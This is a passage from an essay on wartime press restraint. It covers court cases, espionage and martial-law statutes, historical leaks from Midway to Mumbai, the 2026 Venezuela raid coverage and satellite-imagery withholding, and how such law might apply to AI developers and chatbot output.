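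Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He compared publishing the article to publishing troop movements in wartime, and feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could help cause a nuclear war. But he also found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, so he did not base the injunction on the aggregation argument alone.

The order lasted about six months. During that time a researcher found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, describing much of the same design. The government dropped the case and The Progressive published the article. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so it is a weak precedent.

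The case also shows why it is hard to stop the publication of an inference, since anyone else can draw it from the same public material. Delaying a bomb design by six months achieves little, because the design stays dangerous for decades. But an imminent operation may need only two days of secrecy, so a court order could still protect it even if the information would eventually come out. The court would have to act very quickly, though, and an order against one newspaper would not bind people posting abroad.

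Israel's Supreme Court reached a similar standard while interpreting a much harsher law. In 1988 the military censor stopped Ha'ir, a Tel Aviv weekly, from printing parts of an article about the head of the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. The passages criticised his performance and discussed when he would be replaced. The censor argued that the criticism would harm the agency's work and that attention to the date would endanger its head.

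The near-certainty test comes from this case, *Schnitzer v. Chief Military Censor* (1989). Justice Aharon Barak wrote that judges must interpret the old British regulations in light of Israel's democratic values. The court found that neither the criticism nor the date was nearly certain to cause substantial harm, and ordered the censor to let the passages appear.

Barak's test resembles Stewart's, but Israel's procedure is much less favourable to the press. The US government has to persuade a judge before it can stop a story, whereas the Israeli censor can stop it first, leaving the editor to appeal while the news gets old. It is hard to believe that all 1,635 of the censor's outright bans in 2024 met the standard of near certainty.

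### Prosecution afterwards

In the United States, a newspaper may be prosecuted for publishing a story even if no judge would have blocked it in advance. Justice White voted for the newspapers in the Pentagon Papers case, but added that he would have no difficulty upholding convictions under the secrecy laws on facts too weak to justify blocking publication.

The closest American law is 18 U.S.C. 794(b), which comes from the Espionage Act of 1917. In time of war, it applies to anyone who collects, records, publishes or communicates certain military information "with intent that the same shall be communicated to the enemy". The information includes the movement, numbers and disposition of American forces, and the "plans or conduct, or supposed plans or conduct" of military operations. Because the law covers supposed plans, it can apply to guesses as well as leaks. It also covers attempts to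 elicit such information, which could include an enemy agent questioning a chatbot. The maximum penalty is death.

The intent requirement protects most journalists, because knowing that the enemy may read a story is different from wanting the enemy to have it. The phrase "in time of war" may narrow the law further. Congress last declared war in 1942, and lawyers disagree about whether the phrase covers undeclared wars. Even during a declared war, a grand jury declined to indict the Chicago Tribune over its Midway story.

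Other parts of the Espionage Act require prosecutors to prove less. Section 793(e) makes it a crime for someone who has defence information without permission to wilfully pass it on with reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. Prosecutors have rarely used this section against publishers. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in June 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence information. Because of the plea, no appeals court decided whether the First Amendment would have protected him.

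Before the United States entered the Second World War, Edmund Heine, a former car-company manager, gathered information about American aircraft production from newspapers, magazines, catalogues and correspondence, and sent reports to Germany. A jury convicted him of espionage. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court overturned the conviction in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand, because anyone willing to search could lawfully have found the material and the armed forces had not tried to keep it secret.

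Heine combined public facts by hand, as an AI assistant now does on request, and he did it for a hostile reader. The decision therefore strongly supports the view that combining public facts is lawful. But he was charged under a peacetime part of the Act. Section 794(b) covers "any other information relating to the public defense" that might help the enemy, and a court might interpret that phrase more broadly during a war.

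Prosecutors have to prove much less under Ukraine's law. In March 2022, a month after the full-scale Russian invasion began, parliament added article 114-2 to the criminal code. Under martial law or a state of emergency, anyone who spreads information about the movement or location of Ukrainian forces can go to prison for five to eight years if the information makes the place identifiable. The offence does not cover information that the General Staff, the Ministry of Defence or another authorised body has already released. Spreading information about arms deliveries into Ukraine carries three to five years in prison.

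The basic Ukrainian offence does not require an aim of helping Russia, but such an aim, or grave consequences, raises the sentence to between eight and twelve years. The exemption for official releases is narrower than the British rule about widely available information. As the article is worded, someone who forwards a popular Telegram post about a column of tanks can commit a crime even if thousands of people have already seen it. A country under missile attack has a clear reason for such a law, since a careless post can guide a missile as well as a spy's report can. But the law also gives officials considerable control over news about their own army, including news of its mistakes.

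### Whether any of this reaches an AI developer

An American prosecutor would struggle to apply section 794(b) to an AI developer. A company does not intend the enemy to learn about a raid just because it offers the same assistant to millions of strangers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about an Islamic State attack, the Supreme Court refused to treat social media companies as accomplices merely because the group's supporters used services open to everyone. The model's own workings would not establish the required intent, because the law punishes only people and companies.

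The company's position would be worse if it knew that a particular user was choosing targets for an enemy and kept the account open, because a jury might infer intent from that. The American law against material support for terrorism requires less. A company can break it by knowingly providing a service or expert advice to a designated group, whatever the company's aims. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), even for training in peaceful ways to settle disputes. A developer's legal risk therefore depends more on what it knows about its users than on what its model can infer.

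Ukraine's article 114-2 would apply more easily to an AI answer, since it requires no hostile purpose. A prosecutor would still need to find a responsible person, and the engineers who built the assistant would probably never have seen the answer. If they worked abroad, Ukraine would have few practical ways to reach them.

American lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what a model writes. An early ruling on the question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of talking to the company's chatbots. The company argued that the chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including some that treated the app as a defective product, but accepted that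 the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, mainly because people have a right to read it. A good precedent for their view is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the readers' rights, so the foreign senders' rights did not matter.

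Peter Salib, another legal scholar, took the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argued that no person is saying anything when a model produces text, because the model's makers neither choose nor foresee the particular words. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, that the Constitution might apply differently when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI system instead of to people.

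The disagreement may make little difference to an answer that gives the exact hour of a raid, because the exception in *Near* could apply even if the answer is speech. It matters much more for vaguer answers, such as a judgement that war looks likely this month. To suppress those, a government must meet something like Stewart's test if the output has full protection, but an ordinary regulation might be enough if it has none. Readers have the same interest either way, and under *Lamont* it is difficult to see why a voter should lose the right to read about a coming war because a machine wrote the summary.

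An assistant's answer usually goes to one person, but the law can still apply to it. Section 794(b) applies to someone who "communicates" information as well as to someone who publishes it. In defamation law, too, telling one other person is enough. *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia court in May 2025, concerned a false answer in which ChatGPT told a single journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won on other grounds, including that a reasonable reader who had seen its warnings about errors would not have taken the answer as fact. Such a warning would help less in a military case, since an air-defence officer may act on an answer that is only probably right.

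It is less clear who the publisher is. Section 230, an American law, prevents courts from treating online services as the publishers of information that someone else provided. A developer whose assistant quotes a news report and links to it has some claim to this protection. The claim is weaker when the assistant combines several reports into a conclusion that none of them contains. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that the law might not cover AI-generated content. Section 230 would not protect the developer from federal criminal charges in either case.

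A private answer may also look more like advice than journalism. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register as an adviser because every subscriber received the same impersonal recommendations. An assistant is closer to an adviser when it tells one user which road a convoy will take tonight, but also when it tells a frightened resident whether to leave. A regulation that treated all personal answers as unprotected would affect both kinds of answer.

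A prior restraint on an AI assistant would be especially hard to draft. Warren could read Morland's manuscript, but an assistant's answer does not exist until someone asks for it. A court would have to forbid a whole subject or order the company to install a filter, possibly before anyone outside the government knew which operation was coming. An order against "sensitive military information" would be as vague as the press rules that Friedman struck down. An order precise enough to obey might reveal the operation, as the Office of Censorship's note about uranium could have revealed the atomic bomb.

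Governments can pressure a developer informally more easily than they can obtain a court order or prosecute. An AI company may have or want government contracts, although it has no desk at the Pentagon to lose. Governments can also sanction foreign companies, as the United States did with MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images. An American developer could cite *Vullo* against an official's threats if it were willing to sue a customer or regulator. If a company withholds an answer without government coercion, the user has no First Amendment claim, because the amendment restricts only governments.

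## When has publishing done harm, and when has silence?

The argument for withholding military details is that publishing them can cost lives or ruin an operation. To prove this in a particular case, its supporters have to show that the enemy learned of the report, believed it and did something different as a result. Opponents of withholding have to show that publication would have stopped a bad operation or given people time to get out of the way. Historians, judges and press critics have argued over both kinds of evidence in six well-known cases.

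### The Chicago Tribune and Midway, 1942

American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers at the Battle of Midway in early June 1942. The US Navy knew what to expect because it had broken Japan's main fleet code. On 31 May Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, sent his forces a secret message describing the Japanese fleet's organisation and its purpose at Midway. On 7 June the Chicago Tribune printed much of the same information and reported that the Navy had known of the plan in advance. The historian Prados (2017), who published the case files for the National Security Archive at George Washington University, notes that the Tribune had the names of the Japanese warships when nobody else did. Navy analysts found that the article repeated the mistakes in Nimitz's message.

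The information came from Stanley Johnston, a Tribune correspondent who had survived the sinking of the carrier Lexington in May. He sailed home with other survivors on a Navy transport that received Nimitz's message. Johnston first told the Navy he had overheard officers talking about the Japanese ships. Later the same day he said he had been packing when he found a note on a table that listed them. His editor, Pat Maloney, added a mention of naval intelligence and a Washington dateline to the story Johnston had written in Chicago, and both additions pointed towards the codebreakers.

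The battle was over by then, so a rule that protected only imminent operations would have allowed the story. But how the Americans had known where the Japanese ships were was a secret still worth protecting, because the Navy hoped to go on reading Japanese messages. The Tribune's publisher, Robert McCormick, told the Navy that the articles revealed nothing to the Japanese and that Johnston had held his information until after the victory was announced. Time magazine likewise wrote that year that the paper gave away no secret by telling Japan where its own ships had been.

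The wartime code for newspapers did not yet mention enemy warships, and Maloney relied on that gap. The Office of Censorship's confidential warning to radio stations about enemy dispositions is dated the day after the Tribune's story. Johnston had also received his credentials in a rush, just before the Lexington sailed, and the agreement he signed did not require him to submit everything he wrote to the censor.

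President Roosevelt wanted action against the Tribune, but the prosecutor, William Mitchell, soon saw that the case was weak. He would have had to prove intent to harm the United States, under a law that dealt more with handing over documents than with the information in them. The government dropped the espionage charge against Johnston and pursued the Tribune for failing to submit the story to censorship. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy's fleet, then refused to let intelligence officers testify because he expected a trial to keep the leak in the news. The grand jurors never heard why the story mattered, so they refused to indict anyone.

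Japan probably did not notice the leak. According to Prados, the FBI found that Japanese diplomats and businessmen held in the United States had very limited access to the press before they sailed for home on 18 June. Mile 181 (2012), a blog, says that Japan changed its code and procedures within a few weeks, which made the codebreakers' work harder. The blog is a poor source, since it also wrongly says that the grand jury issued an indictment. Even if it is right about the change, navies replaced their codes routinely, so the timing alone would be weak evidence that the leak was the cause. The popular history site War History Online says that Japan never discovered the codebreaking at all. Colonel James Hammond takes a much darker view of the leak, but even he writes only that it "almost had terrifying results".

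The prosecution may have been as risky as the article. In August the government announced that a grand jury would investigate, which publicly signaled that a two-month-old story about Japanese ships had contained something important. Time reported that scores of people in Washington had a good idea what it was.

### The BBC and Goose Green, 1982

The Tribune printed its story after the battle, but in 1982 the BBC World Service reported that a British attack in the Falkland Islands was imminent. British troops had landed on the islands on 21 May to retake them from Argentina. A week later, shortly after the broadcast, the 2nd Battalion of the Parachute Regiment, under Lieutenant-Colonel Herbert Jones, attacked the Argentine garrison at Goose Green and nearby Darwin.

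Jones died in the battle. NZPA's *Slain officer 'intended to sue B.B.C.'* (June 1982) repeats a Sunday Times reporter's account that Jones had told journalists he would sue the BBC for manslaughter because he believed its broadcast had alerted the Argentines. His anger is easy to understand. His brigade commander, Julian Thompson, later recalled in *Oral Interview Major-General (ret'd) Julian Thompson, CB, OBE* (Rickard, 2021) that helicopters had to bring in the battalion's guns after dark so that Argentine observers would not see them.

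The best evidence that the broadcast did harm is that the defenders received reinforcements. According to an official account in The Gazette, the British government's journal of record, an additional regiment joined the original garrison of about 650 on 28 May. But the fighting started before dawn that day, so the reinforcements may have been a response to the attack rather than the broadcast. The garrison also had plenty of other warnings. British aircraft had been bombing the area, Argentine soldiers had seen and fired on British patrols, and the British had captured the commander of an Argentine reconnaissance platoon.

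Rickard asked Thompson whether the "breach of security" and what the British learned from the captured officer had made him think of reinforcing Jones. Thompson replied that he had warned another unit that it might have to help, and that one of its companies eventually flew down. He did not say that the broadcast had changed the Argentine defences. He did regret refusing Jones light armoured vehicles in the mistaken belief that they could not cross the boggy ground. The broadcast was at most one of several causes of the attackers' difficulties.

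The enemy also has to believe a report before acting on it. War History Online's *The BBC's Treason In The Falklands War* says that the Argentine commander heard the broadcast and did not believe it. The article is a popular retelling and weak evidence, but it is plainly hostile to the BBC, and this detail weakens its case. A commander might well doubt that any country would announce its next attack on the radio.

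The Defence Secretary, John Nott, asked whether his ministry's spokesman, Ian McDonald, had given the information to the BBC journalist Christopher Lee, and was assured that McDonald had not. A note declassified in 2017 records the exchange (Nott, Omand and Evans, in *Falklands*). Nott evidently thought a leak from his own department was possible, and a rule for broadcasters would have dealt only with the last stage of such a leak.

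The ministry had also encouraged guesswork by telling the press so little. Thornton (2015), in *Government Media Policy during the Falklands War*, says the ministry stopped off-the-record briefings in April and offered a bare daily statement instead. Journalists with little to report turned to speculation, retired officers and Argentine communiqués. Thornton cites an earlier study by Adams that found speculation on military subjects damaged morale at home more than it hindered the task force. A government that says nothing may therefore cause more public discussion of its options than one that briefs reporters in confidence.

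Confidential briefings had a weakness too, because a request for silence reached only those who attended. On 14 May officials told defence correspondents from the main national outlets that an unexploded bomb had hit the destroyer HMS Glasgow, and asked them not to name the ship. The Glasgow Herald's correspondent belonged to a second group, which had not received that information, and the paper named the ship the next day. An AI company that officials do not brief would likewise not know what to withhold, even if it wanted to cooperate.

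### Live television in Mumbai, 2008

The Mumbai attacks provide much better evidence of an enemy using the news. Ten gunmen from Pakistan attacked the city on 26 November 2008. Several held out in two hotels, the Taj and the Oberoi, and in Nariman House, a Jewish centre, while handlers in Pakistan advised them by telephone. In August 2012 the Supreme Court of India upheld the death sentence of Ajmal Kasab, the only gunman to survive, and commented on the television coverage.

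The judges concluded from transcripts of the calls that the handlers were watching live Indian television. The handlers learned from it that police had captured Kasab and that senior officers were dead. They told the gunmen in the Taj that the building's dome had caught fire, which the gunmen had not known, and advised them to build up the fire. They told the gunmen in the Oberoi that troops were strengthening their position on the roof. In the most dangerous exchange, they told the gunmen in the Taj exactly where some policemen had taken position and the best place to shoot at them from.

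The court nevertheless said it could not establish whether the broadcasts had caused any casualties among the security forces, though it had no doubt that the coverage made their work more difficult and dangerous. Even in this case, where the enemy's own words show that it used the news to direct fire, nobody has tied a particular death to a particular broadcast.

Anyone standing nearby could see much of what the channels showed. But the handlers were in another country and the gunmen were shut inside buildings, so the broadcasts gave them information they could not easily have got otherwise. The handlers watched for hours, picked out the few details that mattered to each group and passed them on within moments. An AI assistant that could follow live video and answer questions about it might do the same for a caller who had no helpers.

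The channels' mistakes may have helped the attackers in a different way. The handlers and gunmen seem to have joked about a report that a body found on a boat was the gang leader's and that his own men had killed him. They also learned from it how little the reporters had worked out.

The judges thought the channels could have shown the same pictures after the operation and had broadcast live for commercial reasons. They also said the coverage had badly damaged the argument that only the media should regulate the media. They did not discuss the best defence of live coverage, which is that it may have helped residents stay away from the shooting.

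The court's remarks carry less legal weight than their tone suggests. In Outlook India's *Media Under Fire*, B. Raman, a retired senior official who had criticised the coverage, explains that the remarks were made in passing and do not bind later courts. The court named no channel. Raman suggested that victims' families might sue if they could match the transcripts to one channel's broadcasts, but warned that the search might fail.

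### The New York Times and the Bay of Pigs, 1961

Critics of press restraint most often cite the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961, Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in southern Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, who defeated them within three days. Some months later, according to WGBH (2016), President John F. Kennedy told Turner Catledge, the managing editor of the New York Times, that printing more about the operation would have "saved us from a colossal mistake". In the usual version, the Times had the invasion plan and suppressed it at Kennedy's request.

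The Times did publish a good deal. Its correspondent Tad Szulc reported from Miami that a CIA-organised invasion was imminent, and editors at first planned to lead the front page of 7 April with his article under a four-column headline. Clifton Daniel, by then the paper's managing editor, described in a 1966 address, *Speech on Coverage of Bay of Pigs Buildup*, how the publisher, Orvil Dryfoos, came down to Catledge's office while colleagues were still laying out the page.

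The editors removed the references to the CIA and the statement that the invasion was imminent. According to the media historian Joseph Campbell, they thought "imminent" was more a prediction than a fact. Catledge did not want to name the CIA without being able to document the charge, so the paper wrote of "U.S. officials" instead. Campbell writes in The Conversation that a four-column headline was hard to justify without the reference to timing. The article still ran at the top of the front page.

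It reported that between 5,000 and 6,000 exiles had trained to overthrow Castro. That number was far too high. Media Myth Alert (2015), Campbell's blog, puts the landing force at about 1,400. On 9 April the front page carried another article by Szulc, which reported that the exiles' leaders expected an invasion to succeed with the help of an uprising inside Cuba, and that their army was in the final stages of training in Central America and Louisiana. Anyone who read the Times that week, including Castro's agents, could see that an invasion was coming, though not on which day or under whose command.

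Writers still disagree about whether Kennedy intervened. The Nation, which had reported on the exiles' training before the Times did, says that he telephoned the publisher and that the Times agreed to cut the story's detail and prominence. Campbell dismisses this as "utter fancy" and points out that White House logs show no calls to Catledge or other senior executives on 6 April, when the editors were preparing the article. The logs may not include every conversation, but The Nation's account needs stronger evidence.

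Kennedy's remark is weak evidence that silence caused the disaster. He had approved the invasion, and blaming the Times for printing too little spread the responsibility. He went ahead although several front-page stories had described the preparations, so the word "imminent" seems unlikely to have changed his mind. Naming the CIA might have made more difference, because the government hoped to hide its part in the operation, but nobody can show that it would have been enough to stop the invasion.

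The editors cut the timing because they could not confirm it, but an editor worried about the exiles' safety would have made the same cut. Concerns about accuracy and security often lead to the same edit, particularly when the detail is a forecast, so it is difficult to tell afterwards which one decided the matter.

### The Atlantic and the Signal messages, 2025

Jeffrey Goldberg of The Atlantic also had both reasons for caution when he received Pete Hegseth's message about the coming Yemen strikes. He did not know whether the chat was genuine. Truthout's *Major Outlets Informed of Plan to Abduct Maduro, But Withheld Reporting* mentions his doubts but counts The Atlantic among outlets that protect military operations. It says the attack killed 15 people, six of them children.

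If Goldberg had published at once and readers had believed him, some of those people might have escaped, but the American pilots might have faced the dangers that the Pentagon's watchdog described. Neither happened because he stayed silent, so nobody can measure how much harm his silence prevented or caused.

The magazine's later decision to print the details is easier to judge, because the danger had passed and readers could compare the messages with what officials had said about them. The eleven-day delay barely reduced the public's ability to hold officials to account, whereas a warning to people near the targets would have had to come in less than three hours.

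### The Venezuela raid, 2026

The same problem arose on a larger scale on the night of 2 January 2026. According to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026), President Trump gave the order at 10:46 pm Washington time, and 150 aircraft took part in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. The first strikes hit Venezuela at around 2 am local time, a little over two hours after the order.

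The next evening, Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026) reported that the New York Times and the Washington Post had learned of the raid shortly before it was due to begin. Semafor wrote that the papers delayed publishing for several hours after the administration warned that a story could expose American troops. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the conversations. The White House, the Pentagon and the Post declined to comment.

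That Sunday, Secretary of State Marco Rubio seemed to confirm the report. According to Poynter, he told ABC that "a number of media outlets" had received leaks and held them. He thanked the outlets, which he did not name, and said that lives could otherwise have been lost.

More than a week later Joe Kahn, the executive editor of the Times, gave a different account in reply to a reader. He wrote that the Times had reported for months on American preparations for action against Venezuela, but "did not have verified details" about the operation to capture Maduro and had not prepared a story. He denied that the paper had withheld anything at the administration's request. He said the Times consults the military when a specific detail could endanger troops, and has sometimes delayed or trimmed stories for that reason, but makes the decision itself. Dan Kennedy (2026), in *New York Times editor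 says his paper did not hold back*, quotes the reply at length and compares the episode to the Bay of Pigs, when in his view the paper also published what it knew and left out what it could not verify. As of 14 January, when Kennedy wrote, Semafor had not corrected its story, and he did not believe the Post had responded to it.

Drew Favakeh, writing for the press-criticism group FAIR, found the denial evasive. Semafor had said only that the Times knew something and did not publish it, not that the paper had verified its information or drafted an article. Favakeh also doubted that the Pentagon would ever verify such a plan for a newspaper beforehand. If so, a rule that editors print only verified details would keep nearly every secret raid out of the paper, even if no one asked it to withhold the story.

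The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Reporters could have heard that a raid was likely that night, and officials could have urged the paper to be careful, while the editors had nothing they were ready to print. Each man also had a motive for his version. Kahn was answering readers who disliked the idea of a deal with the administration. Rubio was explaining why the administration had not told Congress in advance, so it helped him to say that even journalists had seen the need for secrecy. Some news organisations fairly clearly knew of the raid and kept quiet, but whether the Times was one of them is still in dispute.

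Critics objected to the silence because they thought the raid was illegal. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Trump had not asked for its approval. Rubio called the raid a law enforcement operation that did not need congressional approval. The journalist Jasper Nathaniel, quoted in Raw Story's *'What's even the point?' New York Times hammered for 'burying story'*, asked, "Where exactly is the line here?" CJR's *When to Publish News of War* (2026) asked whether the papers had helped the administration carry out an illegal attack. It also acknowledged that the raid may already have been under way when the papers learned of it, and that publishing could have led to far more bloodshed.

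Truthout argued that large outlets often protect operations because the people in charge support them, and pointed to a Post editorial celebrating the raid. That explanation fits the Times badly, since its editorial board, which is separate from the newsroom, called the attack illegal and unwise.

Editors would have had perhaps two hours on the night of the raid to consider whether it was legal, and lawyers were still arguing about that days later. But an editor who never considers legality will protect an unlawful attack just as readily as a lawful one. Reporting the preparations early avoids part of this problem. By Kahn's account, the Times had covered them in considerable detail, which gave Congress and voters time to object before there was an attack time to conceal.

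The strongest criticism is that publication might have saved the people killed by the air strikes, which Favakeh calls a "very real possibility". Early reports, citing a Venezuelan official, put the death toll at 40 or more, then 80 or more, and Favakeh gives a figure of about a hundred. No Americans died, and about half a dozen soldiers were injured. Publication could have saved lives if Trump had cancelled the raid in response. If he had gone ahead, Venezuelan air defences might have been ready, and the fighting might have killed more people on both sides.

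One of the dead was Rosa González, 80. An air strike hit her apartment block in Catia La Mar. Even if she had read that a raid was coming that night, she would not have known that her own building was in danger. She might have known to leave the area if a list of targets had been published, but the air defence crews would have read it too.

### What the record can prove

Documented battlefield harm from press reports is rare in these cases. The Mumbai transcripts are the only direct evidence of an enemy acting on the news, and the court could not trace a casualty to the coverage. The reports before Goose Green and after Midway created risks, but it is unclear whether the enemy acted differently because of them.

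That finding warrants caution for several reasons. A government may hide the harm a story did, since admitting it can reveal to the enemy which secret mattered. For that reason, Admiral King preferred to lose the Tribune case. The best evidence is often in the enemy's files, which historians may not see for decades, if ever. A battle's outcome also has so many causes that even the officers who fought in it find it hard to isolate the effect of one broadcast.

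The most serious difficulty is that editors have usually held back the details most likely to do harm, so there are few cases to show whether holding them back was necessary. The harmlessness of most published war reporting is little evidence that publishing the strike times and landing places they left out would also have been harmless.

Arguments for publication have the same gap, because the disasters that publicity prevented are as hard to count as the deaths that secrecy prevented. If a newspaper story leads a president to drop a plan, historians have no failed invasion to study, and officials have little reason to announce what they had intended. The 2003 ground rules for embedded reporters even prohibited reports about cancelled operations.

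The most informative cases are those in which officials predicted harm and an editor published anyway. Kahn says the Times has often printed military and intelligence stories that officials pressed it to withhold. Governments have good reason to publicise damage from such stories when they can do so safely, so the shortage of proven examples is some evidence that officials overstate the danger fairly often. The evidence would be stronger if someone had followed up a full list of those stories, including the ones whose damage had to stay secret.

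Some official warnings covered more than military operations. The Times held back its report on the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping for a year, according to Truthout, after the Bush administration said that publication would endanger lives. Unlike an attack, the programme had no set time after which the danger would pass, so the request had no natural end. During the delay, readers did not know that their government was monitoring Americans without warrants.

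The evidence is too limited to show that publishing military news generally gets people killed. It better supports withholding a few kinds of detail for a short time, such as police positions during a siege or the hour of a strike that pilots are about to fly. In those cases it is clear how publication could cause harm, and reporting the details a few hours or days later still serves most of the public's interest. It does not serve the people near the target, who need the information before the strike.

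## What happened when satellite companies were asked to hold back?

The editors in those cases decided about one story at a time, but during the Iran war of 2026, the US government asked satellite companies to hold back images of a whole region. Planet Labs, which many newsrooms relied on, withheld nearly four months of images. This is the closest recent test of whether technology companies will restrain themselves when asked. Like an AI company, a satellite company sells a general service to many kinds of customers and rarely has a leaked secret to protect.

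### Shutter control

Shutter control is a government's power to limit what commercial satellites may photograph or sell. Since 1992, American companies have needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to operate imaging satellites, and the licence lets the government order them to withhold images for national security. According to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), such an order is largely safe from a First Amendment challenge because it is addressed to a licensed company rather than a news publisher.

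The government has never formally used this power. It narrowed the power in a 2020 revision of the rules, acknowledging that foreign satellites could take many of the same pictures. Any restriction must now apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

The US government has found other ways to keep images off the market. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. This worked because there was no other seller. American law also limited how sharp commercial images of Israel could be. According to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, NOAA relaxed that limit from 2 metres to 0.4 metres after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already offered sharper pictures. With so many sellers, the limit no longer served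 its purpose.

Companies have also held images back without an order. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, Planet and its competitor Maxar, now called Vantor, limited or delayed pictures of the area. A year earlier, American officials had instead encouraged companies to give the news media pictures of Russian military operations in Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026).

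### From four days to an indefinite hold

Planet has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Its customers usually get the pictures within hours. On 2 March 2026, two days after the war began, CNN published satellite images of an operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six Americans. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack. The next day the New York Times published a first survey of damage to American military sites around the Gulf.

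On 6 March, Planet announced it would hold back new images of the Gulf states for 96 hours. This restriction did not cover Iran, and Planet did not say whether the US authorities had asked for it, according to AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). In a notice dated 9 March, Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. It said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Planet had made the decision independently. Three industry sources told the same publication that officials had quietly urged companies to limit public access.

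Planet was more explicit on 4 April, when it told customers that the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" in a designated area. Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that the company would withhold images dating back to 9 March and expected to do so until the conflict ended. It would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest.

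Planet would not say how large the area was. BBC Verify journalists used their own access to the company's portal and found that the area seemed to cover most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza, according to the BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security non-profit, told Gohd (2026) that she thought it was the first time a company had closed off such a large region (*'It probably will start a precedent'*).

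Planet had reopened its Middle East archive by 5 July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reports that the United States resumed its attacks on Iran on 7 July, and by then Washington had also asked the EU to delay the release of satellite images. On 13 July the Council of the EU (2026) ordered a 24-hour delay on data from its Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites over part of the Gulf of Oman. The published decision listed the area's coordinates. Two weeks later the Council of the EU (2026) declared the publication of that decision null and void, which leaves it unclear whether the delay continued.

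Restrictions on American satellite images continued after Planet's July reopening. Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still described a shortage of pictures in late August. On 6 October Apollo Mapping, which resells satellite images, told customers that it still could not deliver high-resolution pictures of some zones, but that these zones had "shrunk significantly" as tensions eased. Its notice, *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, invited customers to ask whether the area they wanted was available.

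The reports of restrictions in November and December are mostly based on one New York Times opinion piece from 11 November, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), which described a blackout "for much of this year". Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarised the piece on 29 November and noted that Planet had partially restored access. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) repeated the Times's account on 2 December without adding a new restriction. In early December 2026, customers can again buy some, but not all, recent American images of the region, and outsiders can't easily tell what the limits are.

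### Why the companies agreed

Ollie Ballinger, an open-source researcher, gave a simple explanation in the Times piece: the American government is these companies' biggest customer. Planet's defence and intelligence work grew by more than 50% last year, faster than any other part of its business, according to CJR. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, awarded contracts to Planet, Maxar and BlackSky in what it called its largest commercial imagery effort ever. A satellite imaging expert told BBC Verify that "voluntary compliance" by companies with military contracts can really be a response to commercial incentives.

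The government also licenses the companies and could have issued a formal order if they had refused. No one has shown that an official threatened Planet with the loss of a contract or a licence. Such a threat would be unlawful under *Vullo*.

Planet may also have agreed with the request. It had delayed its Gaza pictures in 2023, and its first two restrictions in March came before the request it disclosed in April. Its managers could reasonably have feared that an Iranian missile crew would use one of their pictures to find a barracks.

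Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that its controls followed a policy it had had for years. The policy lets it limit who can order new pictures, or buy existing ones, of places where American and allied forces are "actively operating". But the Washington Post's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) says that both Planet and Vantor complied with government requests. One of these accounts may be wrong, but officials would have had little reason to ask Vantor for much if its policy already did what they wanted. They would also have little reason to ask much of an AI company that already had a rule against discussing American operations, so its users would have no government request to learn about.

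Planet did at least tell its customers where the request came from. Nathaniel Raymond, director of Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the limits were routine and that the only difference was that the public knew about them.

The voluntary request gave the public less protection than an order would have. An order would have had to respect the 2020 limits on area and time, but the April request covered most of a region and had no end date except the end of the war. It also offered no appeal panel like the one available to Israeli editors. In Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), the defence researcher Raoul Cardellini Leipertz argues that governments should not leave such choices to companies alone, and should put them into licence conditions or formal directions where they can.

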